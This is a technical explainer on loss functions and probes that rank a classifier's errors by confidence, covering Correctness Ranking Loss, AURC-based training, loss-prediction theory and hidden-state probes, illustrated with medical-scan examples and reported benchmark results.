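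Once a network classifies all its training cases correctly, no pairs of one right and one wrong prediction are left, so the simple penalty is always zero. Moon and colleagues' *Correctness Ranking Loss* avoids this by comparing cases by their *record*, *v*, which is the share of training passes so far in which the network classified the case correctly. A scan that the network got right in 90 of 100 passes has a record of 0.9, even if it got the scan right in all of the latest 50.

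For a pair in which case *i* has the better record, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CR}}=\max\bigl(0,\ (v_i-v_j)-(c_i-c_j)\bigr)$$

The difference between the two records replaces the fixed margin. Suppose two scans have records of 0.9 and 0.4 and confidences of 0.8 and 0.7. Their records differ by 0.5 but their confidences differ by only 0.1, so the loss is 0.4, even though the order is already correct. If the second record were 0.85, the confidences would only need to differ by 0.05, so the loss would be zero. The loss is always zero for two cases with the same record.

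The record is a stand-in for the true chance of being right, which nobody knows. Moon and colleagues chose it because earlier studies found that networks learn easy cases sooner and forget hard ones more often. In CIFAR-10, images with high records showed complete objects against clear backgrounds, while images with low records showed parts of objects or clutter. They concede that the record isn't a proper statistical estimate, because successive passes over the data in one training run aren't independent.

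A batch of 128 cases contains 8,128 possible pairs. To save time, the program compares each case only with the next one in the batch, and the last with the first, which makes 128 pairs. It then adds the ranking loss to the cross-entropy:

$$L=\sum_i L_{\text{CE}}(i)+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}L_{\text{CR}}(i,j)$$

Moon and colleagues set the weight λ to 1 for their main tests without tuning it. The network needs no extra head, and after training it produces its confidence in a single forward pass.

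### What the loss does in a binary task

With two classes, let *u* be the class-probability confidence and |s| the size of the logit. Cross-entropy raises |s| for a right decision with a gradient of size 1 − u and lowers it for a wrong decision with a gradient of size *u*. When a pair's ranking loss is above zero, it lowers |s| for the case with the worse record and raises it for the other, each with a gradient of size u(1 − u) at that case's own *u*.

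| Confidence | Right decision: upward push from cross-entropy | Wrong decision: downward push from cross-entropy | Downward push from one pair, if the case has the worse record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

For a wrong decision, cross-entropy and the ranking term both lower the confidence, but the ranking term adds little. At a confidence of 0.99, it makes the downward push only 1% stronger. The simple right-wrong penalty would have the same weakness, because it also pushes in the same direction as cross-entropy.

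When a decision is right but the case has a poor record, cross-entropy raises the confidence while Correctness Ranking Loss lowers it. At a confidence of 0.90, the ranking loss from a single pair almost cancels the upward push. Every case belongs to two pairs, so its confidence falls if it has the worse record in both and both ranking losses are above zero. This keeps cross-entropy from raising hard cases to the same confidence as easy ones. New cases that resemble the hard ones should then get lower confidence too, and many of the network's errors will be among them.

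In a binary task, records run from 0 to 1, but the larger of the two class probabilities runs only from 0.5 to 1. If two scans have records of 1 and 0.3, their confidences would have to differ by 0.7 for the loss to reach zero, but they can differ by at most 0.5. Moon and colleagues also allow the difference between the two largest class probabilities as the confidence. With two classes, this difference is 2u − 1, where u is the larger probability. It runs from 0 to 1 and ranks the cases in the same order as u.

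### Results in 2020 and in later tests

The original experiments used image datasets with 10 or 100 classes. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training first and for Correctness Ranking Loss second, averaged over five runs. DenseNet is a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy | AURC × 1,000 | Excess AURC × 1,000 | AUPR for errors |
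|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 75.39% / 76.82% | 71.75 / 61.77 | 38.63 / 32.57 | 0.652 / 0.652 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 94.11% / 94.00% | 9.11 / 6.02 | 7.34 / 4.21 | 0.427 / 0.452 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.87% / 94.71% | 5.15 / 4.92 | 3.82 / 3.49 | 0.442 / 0.452 |
| ResNet110, SVHN | 96.45% / 96.81% | 8.02 / 4.25 | 7.38 / 3.74 | 0.388 / 0.435 |

On CIFAR-100, DenseNet's AURC fell by 9.98, but 3.92 of that came from higher accuracy, which lowers the best possible AURC. Normalized AURC, which adjusts for this, fell from 0.181 to 0.161. AUPR, which depends mainly on the least confident decisions, barely changed, so the improvement was probably among high-confidence decisions.

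The ResNet110 result on CIFAR-10 is clearer evidence about ordering, because AURC fell by a third even though accuracy fell slightly. The improvement for DenseNet on the same images was smaller than the variation between runs. Zhu and colleagues later tested a flat-minima method that doesn't compare cases, and it lowered AURC on a similar network by even more, so a ranking loss isn't the only way to get gains of this size.

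The ranking loss also seems to prevent some of the damage from overtraining. On CIFAR-100, ResNet110's AURC got worse late in ordinary training, as the network overfitted, but kept improving with the ranking loss. The ranking loss also lowered DenseNet's ECE from 12.67% to 8.59%, because holding back confidence in hard cases reduces overconfidence.

The ranking loss helped less when Moon and colleagues averaged the probabilities of five networks. With λ = 1, five networks trained with it did no better on CIFAR-10 than five ordinary ones. Moon and colleagues suspect that the strong penalty makes the networks too similar, and averaging helps only if their mistakes differ. With λ = 0.5, the loss improved AURC on CIFAR-10 for ResNet110 (from 4.01 to 3.72) but worsened it for DenseNet (from 3.02 to 3.17). A developer who can train and run five networks gains more from averaging than from the loss.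 On CIFAR-100, five ordinary DenseNets had an AURC of 47.43, compared with 61.77 for one trained with the ranking loss.

*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the loss again on networks that recognize human actions from video and *optical flow*, a record of how each part of the picture moves.

| Dataset | AURC × 1,000, ordinary / ranking loss | Failure AUROC, ordinary / ranking loss | Accuracy, ordinary / ranking loss |
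|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 29.56 / 26.44 | 0.883 / 0.904 | 86.20% / 85.75% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 115.03 / 107.42 | 0.765 / 0.783 | 74.25% / 73.98% |
| HAC | 42.90 / 36.46 | 0.893 / 0.865 | 82.11% / 83.49% |
| Kinetics-600 | 46.29 / 49.16 | 0.873 / 0.873 | 81.24% / 80.47% |

AURC improved on three of the four datasets, but failure AUROC got worse on HAC. The HAC results are also imprecise, because the published percentages imply that the ordinary network made only about 39 errors. With different networks on HMDB51, failure AUROC improved from 0.882 to 0.891, but accuracy fell from 85.40% to 82.55% and AURC worsened from 31.77 to 37.13. A hospital with these results would have a slightly better ordered queue but noticeably more errors in it. The penalty may cause both effects, because holding down confidence on hard cases can also keep the network from learning them.

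### Ranking without labels

Correctness records need labels, which are expensive in medicine. Li, Hu and Chen (2023), in *Confidence Estimation Using Unlabeled Data*, replace the record with *training consistency*, the share of successive passes through the data in which the network's decision stays the same:

$$v_i=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbf 1\bigl[\hat y_i^{\,t}=\hat y_i^{\,t+1}\bigr]$$

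Here ŷ_i^t is the decision on case *i* after pass *t*, and *T* is the number of passes. The penalty has the same form as Correctness Ranking Loss. The program applies the penalty to all cases and adds a correctness ranking loss and cross-entropy for the labelled ones. In the main experiments, 64 of the 192 cases in each batch had labels.

In one experiment, a network trained on CIFAR-10 with labels for only 10,000 of the 50,000 training images. On the other 40,000, the consistency loss lowered AURC by 20% and excess AURC by 33%. The smaller fall in AURC implies that the classifier became slightly less accurate. Training used the consistency scores of those 40,000 images, so the result shows that the network learned to reproduce the scores but doesn't show how it would rank new images.

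Consistency can also be high when the prediction is wrong. If a network decides "no tumour" on the same tumour scan in every pass, the scan's correctness record is 0 but its consistency is 1. The consistency loss then pushes the network towards high confidence that the tumour is absent. Consistency ranked the unlabelled images better than the softmax output did throughout training, but worse than the correctness record, which Li and colleagues could calculate because the benchmark does have labels for these images.

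They also prove that the loss limits how far the AURC of the network's confidence can differ from the AURC of consistency, but this limit is very loose in practice. It equals the total loss over all pairs, divided by the number of cases and by the smallest relevant difference in consistency, which can be as small as 1/299 after 300 passes. With 1,000 cases and an average loss of 0.01 per pair, the limit would be about 1,500, while AURC can't exceed 1.

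### The accuracy-versus-uncertainty loss

Another approach compares each case with a threshold instead of with another case. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, sort each batch into the four groups of the earlier table: right or wrong, and confident or unconfident. Their measure is the share of cases in the two desirable groups, which are right and confident (RC) and wrong and unconfident (WU). The other two groups are right and unconfident (RU) and wrong and confident (WC). The loss is

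$$L_{\text{AvU}}=\ln\left(1+\frac{n_{RU}+n_{WC}}{n_{RC}+n_{WU}}\right)$$

Of the 1,000 scans in that table, 860 are in the desirable groups and 140 are not, so the loss is ln(1 + 140/860) = 0.15. The program first trains the network for a few passes without this loss. It then sets the threshold halfway between the average uncertainties of right and wrong decisions, and adds the loss, multiplied by a weight, to the usual objective.

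*Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), in its critique of this loss, objects that an error just past the threshold and a severely overconfident error count equally. That is true of whole counts, which have no useful gradient. Krishnan and Tickoo therefore train on soft counts, in which each case adds a fraction that depends on its confidence and its uncertainty. A confident error adds

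$$(1-u)\,\bigl(1-\tanh H\bigr)$$

where *H* is the entropy of the class probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when they are equal, and tanh squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1.

In a binary task, the gradient of this fraction pushes an overconfident error towards even higher confidence. Suppose the threshold is at a confidence of about 0.80. An error with a confidence of 0.85 adds 0.09 to the count of confident errors, while one with 0.99 adds only 0.009, so lowering the second error's confidence to 0.85 would increase the loss. Crossing the threshold would reduce the loss in a sudden jump, which the gradient doesn't reflect. Any reduction in confidence therefore has to come from cross-entropy, which pushes strongly towards lower confidence on errors.

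Krishnan and Tickoo report better calibration than existing methods on corrupted and unfamiliar images in many-class tasks. Those results don't show that the loss ranks errors well in binary tasks. They also use the loss to choose a temperature after training, but in a binary task, changing the temperature can't change how predictions are ordered by confidence.

### AURC as a training loss

A developer can also train on AURC, which many of these papers use for evaluation. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of the selective risk a user would get if the coverage were chosen at random. It also introduced SELE, a simpler lower bound on AURC, as a training loss. SELE trains only a confidence score on top of a fixed classifier. Zhou and colleagues showed in 2025 that the lower bound is unnecessary, because computing AURC takes little more than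 sorting the batch. Developers can use AURC to train the classifier as well as the score.

As a weighted count, AURC multiplies each error by a weight α that rises with the decision's confidence rank. Neither part has a useful gradient, because an error is either 0 or 1 and a rank changes in whole steps. For training, a program can replace the error with the cross-entropy ℓ and the rank with a smooth approximation. The gradient for one case then has two parts:

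$$\nabla(\alpha\,\ell)=\alpha\,\nabla\ell+\ell\,\nabla\alpha$$

The first part is ordinary training with more weight on confident cases, and the second part changes the order of the cases. Lowering a case's confidence lowers its weight, which reduces the weighted loss in proportion to the case's cross-entropy. An error with a confidence of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 2.30, while a right decision with the same confidence has 0.11, so the downward push on the error is about 22 times as strong. Since ranks are relative, the error falls below the right decision. The push is also stronger near the top of the ranking, where a small change in rank changes the weight more. The effect is five times as large at the 90th percentile of confidence as at the median.

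An early version of a follow-up paper, *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026), tested this loss in an equal mix with cross-entropy. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 77.2% with cross-entropy alone, 77.4% with the mix when the largest class probability measured confidence, and 71.9% with the mix when entropy did. The smoothing of the ranks also affects accuracy. With entropy, ResNet50 reached 94.3% on CIFAR-10 at one smoothing setting and 91.0% at another. With two classes, entropy and the largest class probability always rank the cases in the same order, but their gradients differ.

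The January 2026 version of the paper drops the heavy weight on confident cases, on the grounds that the order among very confident decisions usually means little. In its new loss, the weight rises with confidence up to a chosen cutoff and stays constant above it. If the cutoff is the median, every case in the more confident half has a weight of 1.39, and a case at the 25th percentile has a weight of 0.58. The cap makes training less sensitive to a few confident cases with wrong labels, but it also removes the extra penalty on confident errors that nobody reviews. The new loss is designed to improve calibration, and its reported successes are mostly there, so there is little evidence yet on how well it ranks errors.

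Luo and colleagues use a form of AURC as a reward for language models. A reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so the ranks don't need a smooth approximation.

### Comparing two views of the same case

Some recent penalties compare two confidences for a single case. The method that Liu and colleagues propose in the 2026 video study is for networks that combine several kinds of input. They noticed that the combined confidence is sometimes lower than the confidence from one input alone, and that this happens more often when the combined decision is wrong. With two inputs, their penalty is

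$$L=\tfrac12\bigl[\max(0,\,c_1-c)+\max(0,\,c_2-c)\bigr]$$

where *c* is the combined confidence and c₁ and c₂ are the confidences from each input alone. Suppose a network is 90% confident from a scan, 60% confident from the patient's history, and 70% confident from both together. The penalty is half of 0.2, or 0.1. Its gradient raises the combined confidence and lowers the scan-only confidence with equal strength.

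On HMDB51, the penalty alone improved error detection, lowering AURC from 29.56 to 24.48 and raising failure AUROC from 0.883 to 0.903. Liu and colleagues argue that the network learns to reduce the overconfidence of the unreliable input instead of raising the combined confidence, which could hide a sign of error. Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

The method combines the penalty with artificial hard cases. It swaps some internal features between the two inputs and trains the network to assign part of the probability to an extra "outlier" class, in proportion to the amount swapped. This gives the network ambiguous examples even when it makes few real errors. With both parts, AURC fell to 19.97 and failure AUROC rose to 0.920. The full method also had a lower AURC than Correctness Ranking Loss on all four video datasets.

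*Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of a ranking term used alongside a Brier term. A model that answers questions about images can answer "yellow" to a question about a banana's colour without using the picture, and a confidence score based on its ordinary behaviour may not reveal this. The paper's method leaves the model unchanged and trains a small network on the model's internal state to predict whether the answer will be right.

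During training, the program records the model's internal state twice, once with the real image and once with a black image of the same size. If the model answers correctly with the real image, a ranking term penalizes the small network unless its confidence for the real image exceeds its confidence for the black one by a margin. For example, if the confidences are 0.7 and 0.6 and the margin is 0.2, the penalty is 0.1. The ranking term excludes wrong answers because they are wrong whether or not the model used the image. The full loss also includes cross-entropy and a Brier term. After training, the method needs only the real image.

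Khanmohammadi and colleagues then removed the terms in turn. The results are averages over five vision-language models, with five training runs for each:

| Training loss | Failure AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, Brier and ranking | 0.786 | 7.09% | 0.184 |
| Without the Brier term | 0.780 | 8.48% | 0.190 |
| Without the ranking term | 0.753 | 8.13% | 0.196 |
| Cross-entropy only | 0.753 | 9.15% | 0.199 |

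Removing the ranking term lowered failure AUROC by 0.033, while removing the Brier term lowered it by 0.006. Removing the Brier term had a larger effect on ECE, but removing the ranking term worsened the Brier score more, which also rewards good separation. Cross-entropy already provided some of the same training signal as the Brier term.

The ablation may exaggerate the benefit of the ranking term. A network trained with cross-entropy alone, with its settings tuned separately, reached 0.766, which cuts the full method's advantage to about 0.02. The advantage varied between models, from less than 0.005 for Gemma to about 0.03 for Qwen. The ranking term also supplied new information, the model's state without the image, so the ablation doesn't show that ranking right decisions above wrong ones on the same data would help as much.

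### Too few pairs, wrong labels and memorized cases

The shortage of errors that hampers confidence heads also affects right-wrong penalties. If 1% of training decisions are wrong, a batch of 128 contains about one error. Comparing neighbours gives between two and three right-wrong pairs per batch, and many of those may already have a large enough confidence gap. Comparing all cases would give about 160 pairs, but nearly all would involve the same one or two errors. This shortage may help explain why the batch-wise ranking loss that Corbière and colleagues tried on a separate head did worse than plain regression.

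Adding more errors to each batch can also lower confidence on right decisions. Singh and colleagues varied the proportion of errors for their regression head. With very few errors, the average ranking was good, but many errors still passed a threshold that accepted 95% of right decisions. As the proportion rose, AUPR gradually fell. With 0.3 errors for every right decision, confidence on errors stayed below 0.5, but confidence on right decisions spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. A hospital using that head would catch its errors but also have to review many correct decisions.

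Correctness records reduce the shortage because a correctly classified case can still have a poor record. However, Moon and colleagues observed that modern networks classify most training cases correctly for almost all of training, and they consider ranking those cases against each other meaningless. The useful comparisons come from the minority of cases with lower records.

Wrong labels are likely to be common in that minority. Suppose someone has labelled a clear tumour scan "no tumour". The network predicts "tumour" for the first 200 of 300 passes and then memorizes the wrong label, which leaves the scan with a record of 0.33. The loss therefore holds down confidence on an easy case, and perhaps on similar scans too. The pair penalty has a fixed strength, whereas the cross-entropy gradient on the logit is greatest when the network is confident and the label disagrees. Wrong labels affect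 training on plain AURC more, because mislabelled cases are often among the confident errors that it weights most heavily.

Systematic mistakes in the labels are harder to detect. If a hospital's readers regularly missed one kind of small tumour, the network may learn to miss it too. Each of those scans would have a high correctness record, because the record measures agreement with the label. The ranking loss would then encourage high confidence on the errors the hospital most needs to find.

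Memorization makes the records less informative even when every label is right. A network that trains for 300 passes from random weights produces detailed records, but a large pretrained network may need only three passes to fit a hospital's scans. After three passes, a record can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and most will probably be 1. Pairs with equal records incur no loss, so the ranking term would then have almost no effect. A developer could instead split the scans into five parts, train five networks that each leave out one part, repeat this several times, and record how often the networks correctly classify each scan when it is held out. This would take many training runs, but the records would reflect how hard each scan is for a network that has never seen it.

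## Can a separate confidence signal know more than the class probability?

A confidence head can improve the ordering of errors only if the class probability misses relevant information in the input. In a binary task, if a classifier outputs the true probability given everything in its input, no second signal computed from the same input can order its errors better on average.

### The theoretical limit

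Suppose a network's tumour probability *p* is exactly right, so that a share *p* of patients with scans like this one have a tumour. The network picks the more probable class, so its chance of error is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Its class-probability confidence is the larger of the two, which equals its true chance of being right, *q*.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that, for any fixed classifier, accepting cases in order of *q* gives the lowest selective risk at every coverage. This is because if a hospital accepts a decision with a 0.8 chance of being right and defers one with a 0.9 chance, swapping them lowers the expected number of errors by 0.1 without changing coverage.

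*Know When to Abstain* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about the best way to test one hypothesis against another. The best score for separating right decisions from wrong ones is a likelihood ratio, which compares how common an input *x* is among the two groups. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy,

$$\frac{P(x\mid\text{right})}{P(x\mid\text{wrong})}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1-a}{a}$$

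The ratio rises with *q*, so both rank the cases in the same order. The lemma applies at every threshold, so no other score computed from the same input can have a higher expected failure AUROC.

The limit applies only when the class probability is the true probability, not just a calibrated one. Classifier A was calibrated, but it assigned 0.90 to everything, so almost any informative signal would improve on it. The limit also doesn't apply when the confidence signal uses new information, such as the patient's history or a second scan.

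In a binary task, a better confidence signal is also a better class probability. Suppose a network predicts "no tumour" and a reliable confidence head gives that prediction a 0.3 chance of being right. The tumour probability must then be 0.7, so the hospital should reverse the prediction. With more than two classes, evidence that a prediction is wrong doesn't reveal which class is right.

### Loss-prediction advantage

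A *loss predictor* estimates how large a classifier's loss will be on each case. The classifier already provides an estimate of its own, because a confidence *u* implies an error probability of 1 − *u*. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, define a loss predictor's *advantage* as its improvement over this self-estimate in mean squared error. If *e* is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and *r* is the loss predictor's estimate, then

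$$\mathrm{Adv}=\mathbb E\bigl[(e-(1-u))^2\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[(e-r)^2\bigr]$$

This is the version that Rabanser and Papernot use. Gollakota and colleagues mostly work with proper scoring rules as the loss.

The first term is the Brier score of the network's own confidence, and the second is the Brier score of the separate signal. An ideal loss predictor would leave only the irreducible loss, so the largest possible advantage is the calibration loss plus the grouping loss (the loss from giving equal confidence to decisions with different chances of being right).

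Only the grouping part requires information beyond the class probability. In the earlier example, half the scans are easy (a 98% chance of a right decision) and half are hard (82%). If a network gives every scan a confidence of 0.90, the largest possible advantage is only 0.0064, yet an ideal loss predictor would raise failure AUROC from 0.50 to 0.72. If a network instead gives easy scans 0.60 and hard ones 0.55, the largest possible advantage is 17 times as large, but all of it comes from correcting the scale. The size of the advantage therefore doesn't show how much better a signal orders errors.

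### The link to multicalibration

Gollakota and colleagues prove that finding a loss predictor with an advantage is about as hard as finding a group of cases where the classifier is miscalibrated. They measure miscalibration across groups by

$$\mathrm{MCE}=\max_{w}\bigl|\mathbb E[(y-p)\,w(x)]\bigr|$$

where *y* is 1 if the patient has a tumour and *w* is a function between −1 and 1 that picks out a group, such as scans from one machine. Half of the largest advantage can't exceed this error. In the other direction, the error can't exceed the square root of the largest advantage available to a slightly wider family of loss predictors.

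The proof turns a loss predictor into a group. If the loss is the squared error (y − p)², the network's self-estimate is p(1 − p), and the difference between the two is

$$(y-p)^2-p(1-p)=(y-p)(1-2p)$$

A loss predictor has an advantage only if it departs from the self-estimate in ways that match this difference. Multiplying those departures by 1 − 2p gives a function *w* that picks out miscalibrated cases. The factor 1 − 2p is zero at p = 0.5, where the squared loss is 0.25 whether or not the patient has a tumour. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 therefore predicts its own squared loss perfectly, even if it is badly calibrated.

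If the loss predictor uses only *p*, an advantage reveals ordinary miscalibration. If it also uses the input or the network's internal features, an advantage can reveal miscalibration within groups that *p* doesn't separate.

So after training, either a network's confidence head has little advantage over its class probability, or the class probability could be better. Gollakota and colleagues still see a use for the head during training, when it can reveal regions where the main classifier does badly. They also expect gains when a hospital has information that the developer lacked, such as a doctor's observations.

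The experiments used two binary tasks, predicting credit-card defaults and responses to bank marketing. Loss predictors had a larger advantage when the classifier's worst subgroup was more poorly calibrated. Logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks were well calibrated overall, and for them the advantage was negligible even within subgroups. Ordinary miscalibration may explain much of the advantage elsewhere, so these results support the theorem but don't show how much a loss predictor would improve the ordering.

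### How much of the gap is ranking error?

The doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) compares a selective classifier with a perfect one that accepts every correct decision before any wrong one. If the classifier's overall accuracy is *a*, the perfect version has accuracy 1 up to coverage *a*, and a/κ at any higher coverage κ. The *selective classification gap* at each coverage is the perfect version's accuracy minus the classifier's. Averaged over all coverages, the gap equals excess AURC.

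The thesis, and the paper with Papernot based on the same work, trace the gap to five sources:

- Bayes noise, which comes from cases that are ambiguous to anyone
- approximation error, which arises when the model is too simple for the task
- ranking error
- statistical noise from a limited test set
- practical problems such as incomplete training or a change in the data

Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases:

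$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(\kappa)=\mathbb E[q\mid\text{best share }\kappa]-\mathbb E[q\mid\text{accepted share }\kappa]$$

Suppose a network gives every scan, easy or hard, a confidence of 0.90, and a hospital accepts half of them. The accepted half is a random mixture with 90% accuracy, whereas accepting only the easy scans would give 98%. The ranking error is the difference, 0.08. The full gap to perfect accuracy is 0.10, but no score could remove the other 0.02, because nothing in the easy scans reveals which ones the network gets wrong.

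The sum of the five terms is an upper limit on the gap. In this example, Bayes noise among the accepted scans is 0.10 if the network always picks the more probable class. Adding ranking error brings the total to 0.18, although the gap is only 0.10. A developer can use the terms to look for causes of the gap but shouldn't treat them as shares of it.

Rabanser and Papernot also use the loss-prediction advantage to limit ranking error. Let Adv* be the largest advantage that any loss predictor could have with the same input. They state that ranking error is at most √(2 Adv*) at every coverage, but their proof drops a division by coverage, which matters when coverage is low. For class-probability confidence, a limit that does hold is

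$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(\kappa)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{Adv}^*}{\kappa}}$$

For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 decisions are certain to be right and the rest each have a 90% chance of being right, but the network gives them all the same calibrated confidence, 0.901. Adv* is only 0.0001, but if the hospital accepts 1% of cases, the ranking error is 0.099, well above the original formula's limit of 0.014. The corrected limit is 0.14. A tiny advantage therefore does not guarantee a small ranking error when a system decides only its most confident cases.

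To test the link, Rabanser and Papernot trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of each training set. After each pass through the data, they used the other 20% to train a small network to predict the classifier's errors from its 512 internal features, then measured the small network's advantage on test images. The advantage hardly changed during training on CIFAR-10, grew substantially on CIFAR-100, and grew even more on StanfordCars, a set of photographs of cars in 196 categories.

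Temperature scaling didn't remove these gains, which suggests they came from more than general overconfidence. However, averaging five networks kept the advantage from growing on all three datasets. The averaged probability seems to contain most of the information about errors that a loss predictor could otherwise extract from the features.

The published curves show how much the advantage has changed since the first pass, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the advantage was zero. Contrary to Rabanser and Papernot's conclusion, the easy and hard scans show that the size of the advantage can't precisely measure the remaining ranking error, because ordinary miscalibration also contributes to the advantage.

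### Which features does softmax confidence ignore?

The last layer of a binary classifier computes a logit as a weighted sum of features, and the class probability depends only on that logit. With 768 features, the feature vector can vary in 768 independent directions, but only one changes the probability. Two inputs whose features differ only in the other 767 directions get the same confidence. A separate confidence signal could use those directions, but this would help only if some of them also carry information about errors.

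Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, studied this question for image classifiers with 1,000 classes, where the one direction that affects confidence varies from image to image. They compared ways of measuring how unusual an image's features are. Used alone, a measure that compared the image with its predicted class had a failure AUROC 5.6 percentage points higher than one that compared it with all classes. The difference shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined each measure with softmax confidence, which already contained most of the information the better measure added.

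The most useful remaining information was in variation that the main feature directions don't capture. Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, first finds the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and removes them. It then measures the distance from what is left to similar remainders in the predicted class. Finally, it converts this distance and the softmax confidence to percentile scores, s_r and s_m, and combines them:

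$$S=w\ln s_m+(1-w)\ln s_r$$

The weight *w*, chosen on a validation set, was 0.95 for the networks with the best softmax confidence and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, the weakest of the main group. The table gives averages over 77 sets of corrupted or unusual images, with softmax confidence first and the combined score second.

| Network | Failure AUROC | Excess AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 / 0.855 | 58.2 / 57.8 |
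| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 / 0.858 | 61.4 / 56.9 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 / 0.841 | 87.5 / 78.0 |

The gains were small, and they were larger when softmax confidence was worse. Of two ViT-B/16 versions with different fine-tuning, the one with weaker softmax confidence gained 0.42 percentage points of AUROC and the other gained 0.08. This agrees with the theoretical limit, since a separate signal can add less when the class probability already ranks errors well.

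CANARY can't detect an error if the image looks like a typical member of the wrong class. A tumour that resembles normal tissue in every feature would have a small distance and high confidence, and such errors may be the ones a hospital most needs to find.

### A probe of a 3D vision model

Much larger gains are possible when the model's confidence refers to something other than its decision. VGGT, a model that reconstructs a scene from photographs, reports confidence in the position of each point but not in where it places the cameras. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (Srinivasan and Nordström, 2026) tested whether the model's internal features reveal when the camera placement is wrong.

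Srinivasan and Nordström used 903 difficult pairs of photographs on which people had marked matching points. For each point in the first photograph, the predicted cameras imply a line in the second on which its match should lie. A pair counted as a failure if the typical distance from the line was more than 50 pixels, as it was for 35% of pairs. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts failure from the frozen model's features, and tested it only on categories of photographs it hadn't seen in training.

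The probe had a failure AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.797 for VGGT's own confidence. A classifier that used all of VGGT's outputs reached only 0.777, so the probe wasn't just combining those outputs. The AURC was 0.096 for the probe, 0.154 for VGGT's confidence and 0.070 for a perfect ordering. The probe therefore closed about 70% of the gap between VGGT's confidence and a perfect ordering. Among the half of the pairs that each score ranked highest, 3.8% were failures with the probe and 12.4% with VGGT's confidence.

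Srinivasan and Nordström also divided the pairs into four equal groups by VGGT's confidence:

| Confidence group | AUROC of VGGT's confidence | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Second quarter | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Third quarter | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Highest quarter | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The near-chance values for VGGT's confidence are partly expected, because any score loses much of its ability to rank cases when their scores are similar. The probe's results are more informative, because the probe would also be near chance within narrow bands of confidence if VGGT's confidence contained everything the features reveal about failure.

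The useful features appear partway through the model. A probe of the layers that process each photograph separately never exceeded an AUROC of 0.652. In the layers that combine the two photographs, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.93 over four layers. Results were similar for a second reconstruction model, π³, where the probe reached 0.917 and the model's own confidence reached 0.622.

These results don't contradict the theoretical limit, because VGGT's point confidence doesn't estimate whether the predicted cameras are correct. They show how much a confidence score can miss when it estimates something else, but they are weaker evidence that a probe would improve on the class probability of a well-trained binary classifier.

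### Hidden states of language models

A language model passes its input through many layers, and each layer adds an update to a list of numbers called the *hidden state*. When the model answers a multiple-choice question, its probabilities depend on the final hidden state, but the earlier updates may also contain information about errors.

*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) describes these updates with simple measurements, such as how large each update is, whether it points in the same direction as the previous one, and whether it opposes the state built up so far. A probe combines these measurements with the probability of the chosen answer. Across nine models and five tasks with four options each, the probe had a lower AURC than that probability alone in 41 of 45 comparisons.

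The gains varied widely. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, AURC fell from 0.505 to 0.287 for Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 0.111 to 0.109 for Qwen2.5-14B. As with the image classifiers, the gains were largest where the class probability ranked errors worst, partly because there was more room for improvement.

The best place to read the hidden state depends on when the system has to decide. *HARISSA* (2026), which routes questions between language models of different sizes, found that the state after an answer predicts correctness better than the state before it. The later state reflects what the model wrote as well as the question. However, a system that uses the earlier state can avoid generating a doubtful answer.

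A probe can also score well just by detecting hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates this from detecting wrong answers by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. Detecting hard cases is still useful for deferral, because the hospital makes one decision per scan and wants to review the difficult ones. It won't help a user choose between two answers to the same question.

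### When a probe's gain disappears

A probe learns which features accompanied errors in its training data. If errors have a different cause in new data, those features may no longer be informative. Srinivasan and Nordström applied their probe without retraining to two other collections of photographs, and compared it with new probes trained on each collection:

| Collection and type of failure | VGGT's confidence | Original probe | New probe |
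|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoTourism, camera rotation wrong by over 15° | 0.906 | 0.975 | 0.891 |
| ScanNet, camera rotation wrong by over 5° | 0.587 | 0.795 | 0.823 |
| ScanNet, rotation or direction of movement wrong by over 15° | 0.636 | 0.442 | 0.910 |

The original probe transferred to rotation failures, although the PhotoTourism result rests on only 22 of them. In the last row, 113 of the 115 failures were errors in the direction of the camera's movement, with hardly any rotation error. Most occurred when the two cameras were close together, which makes that direction hard to determine. The original probe did slightly worse than chance on these failures, but the new probe's AUROC of 0.910 shows that the features still contained information about them.

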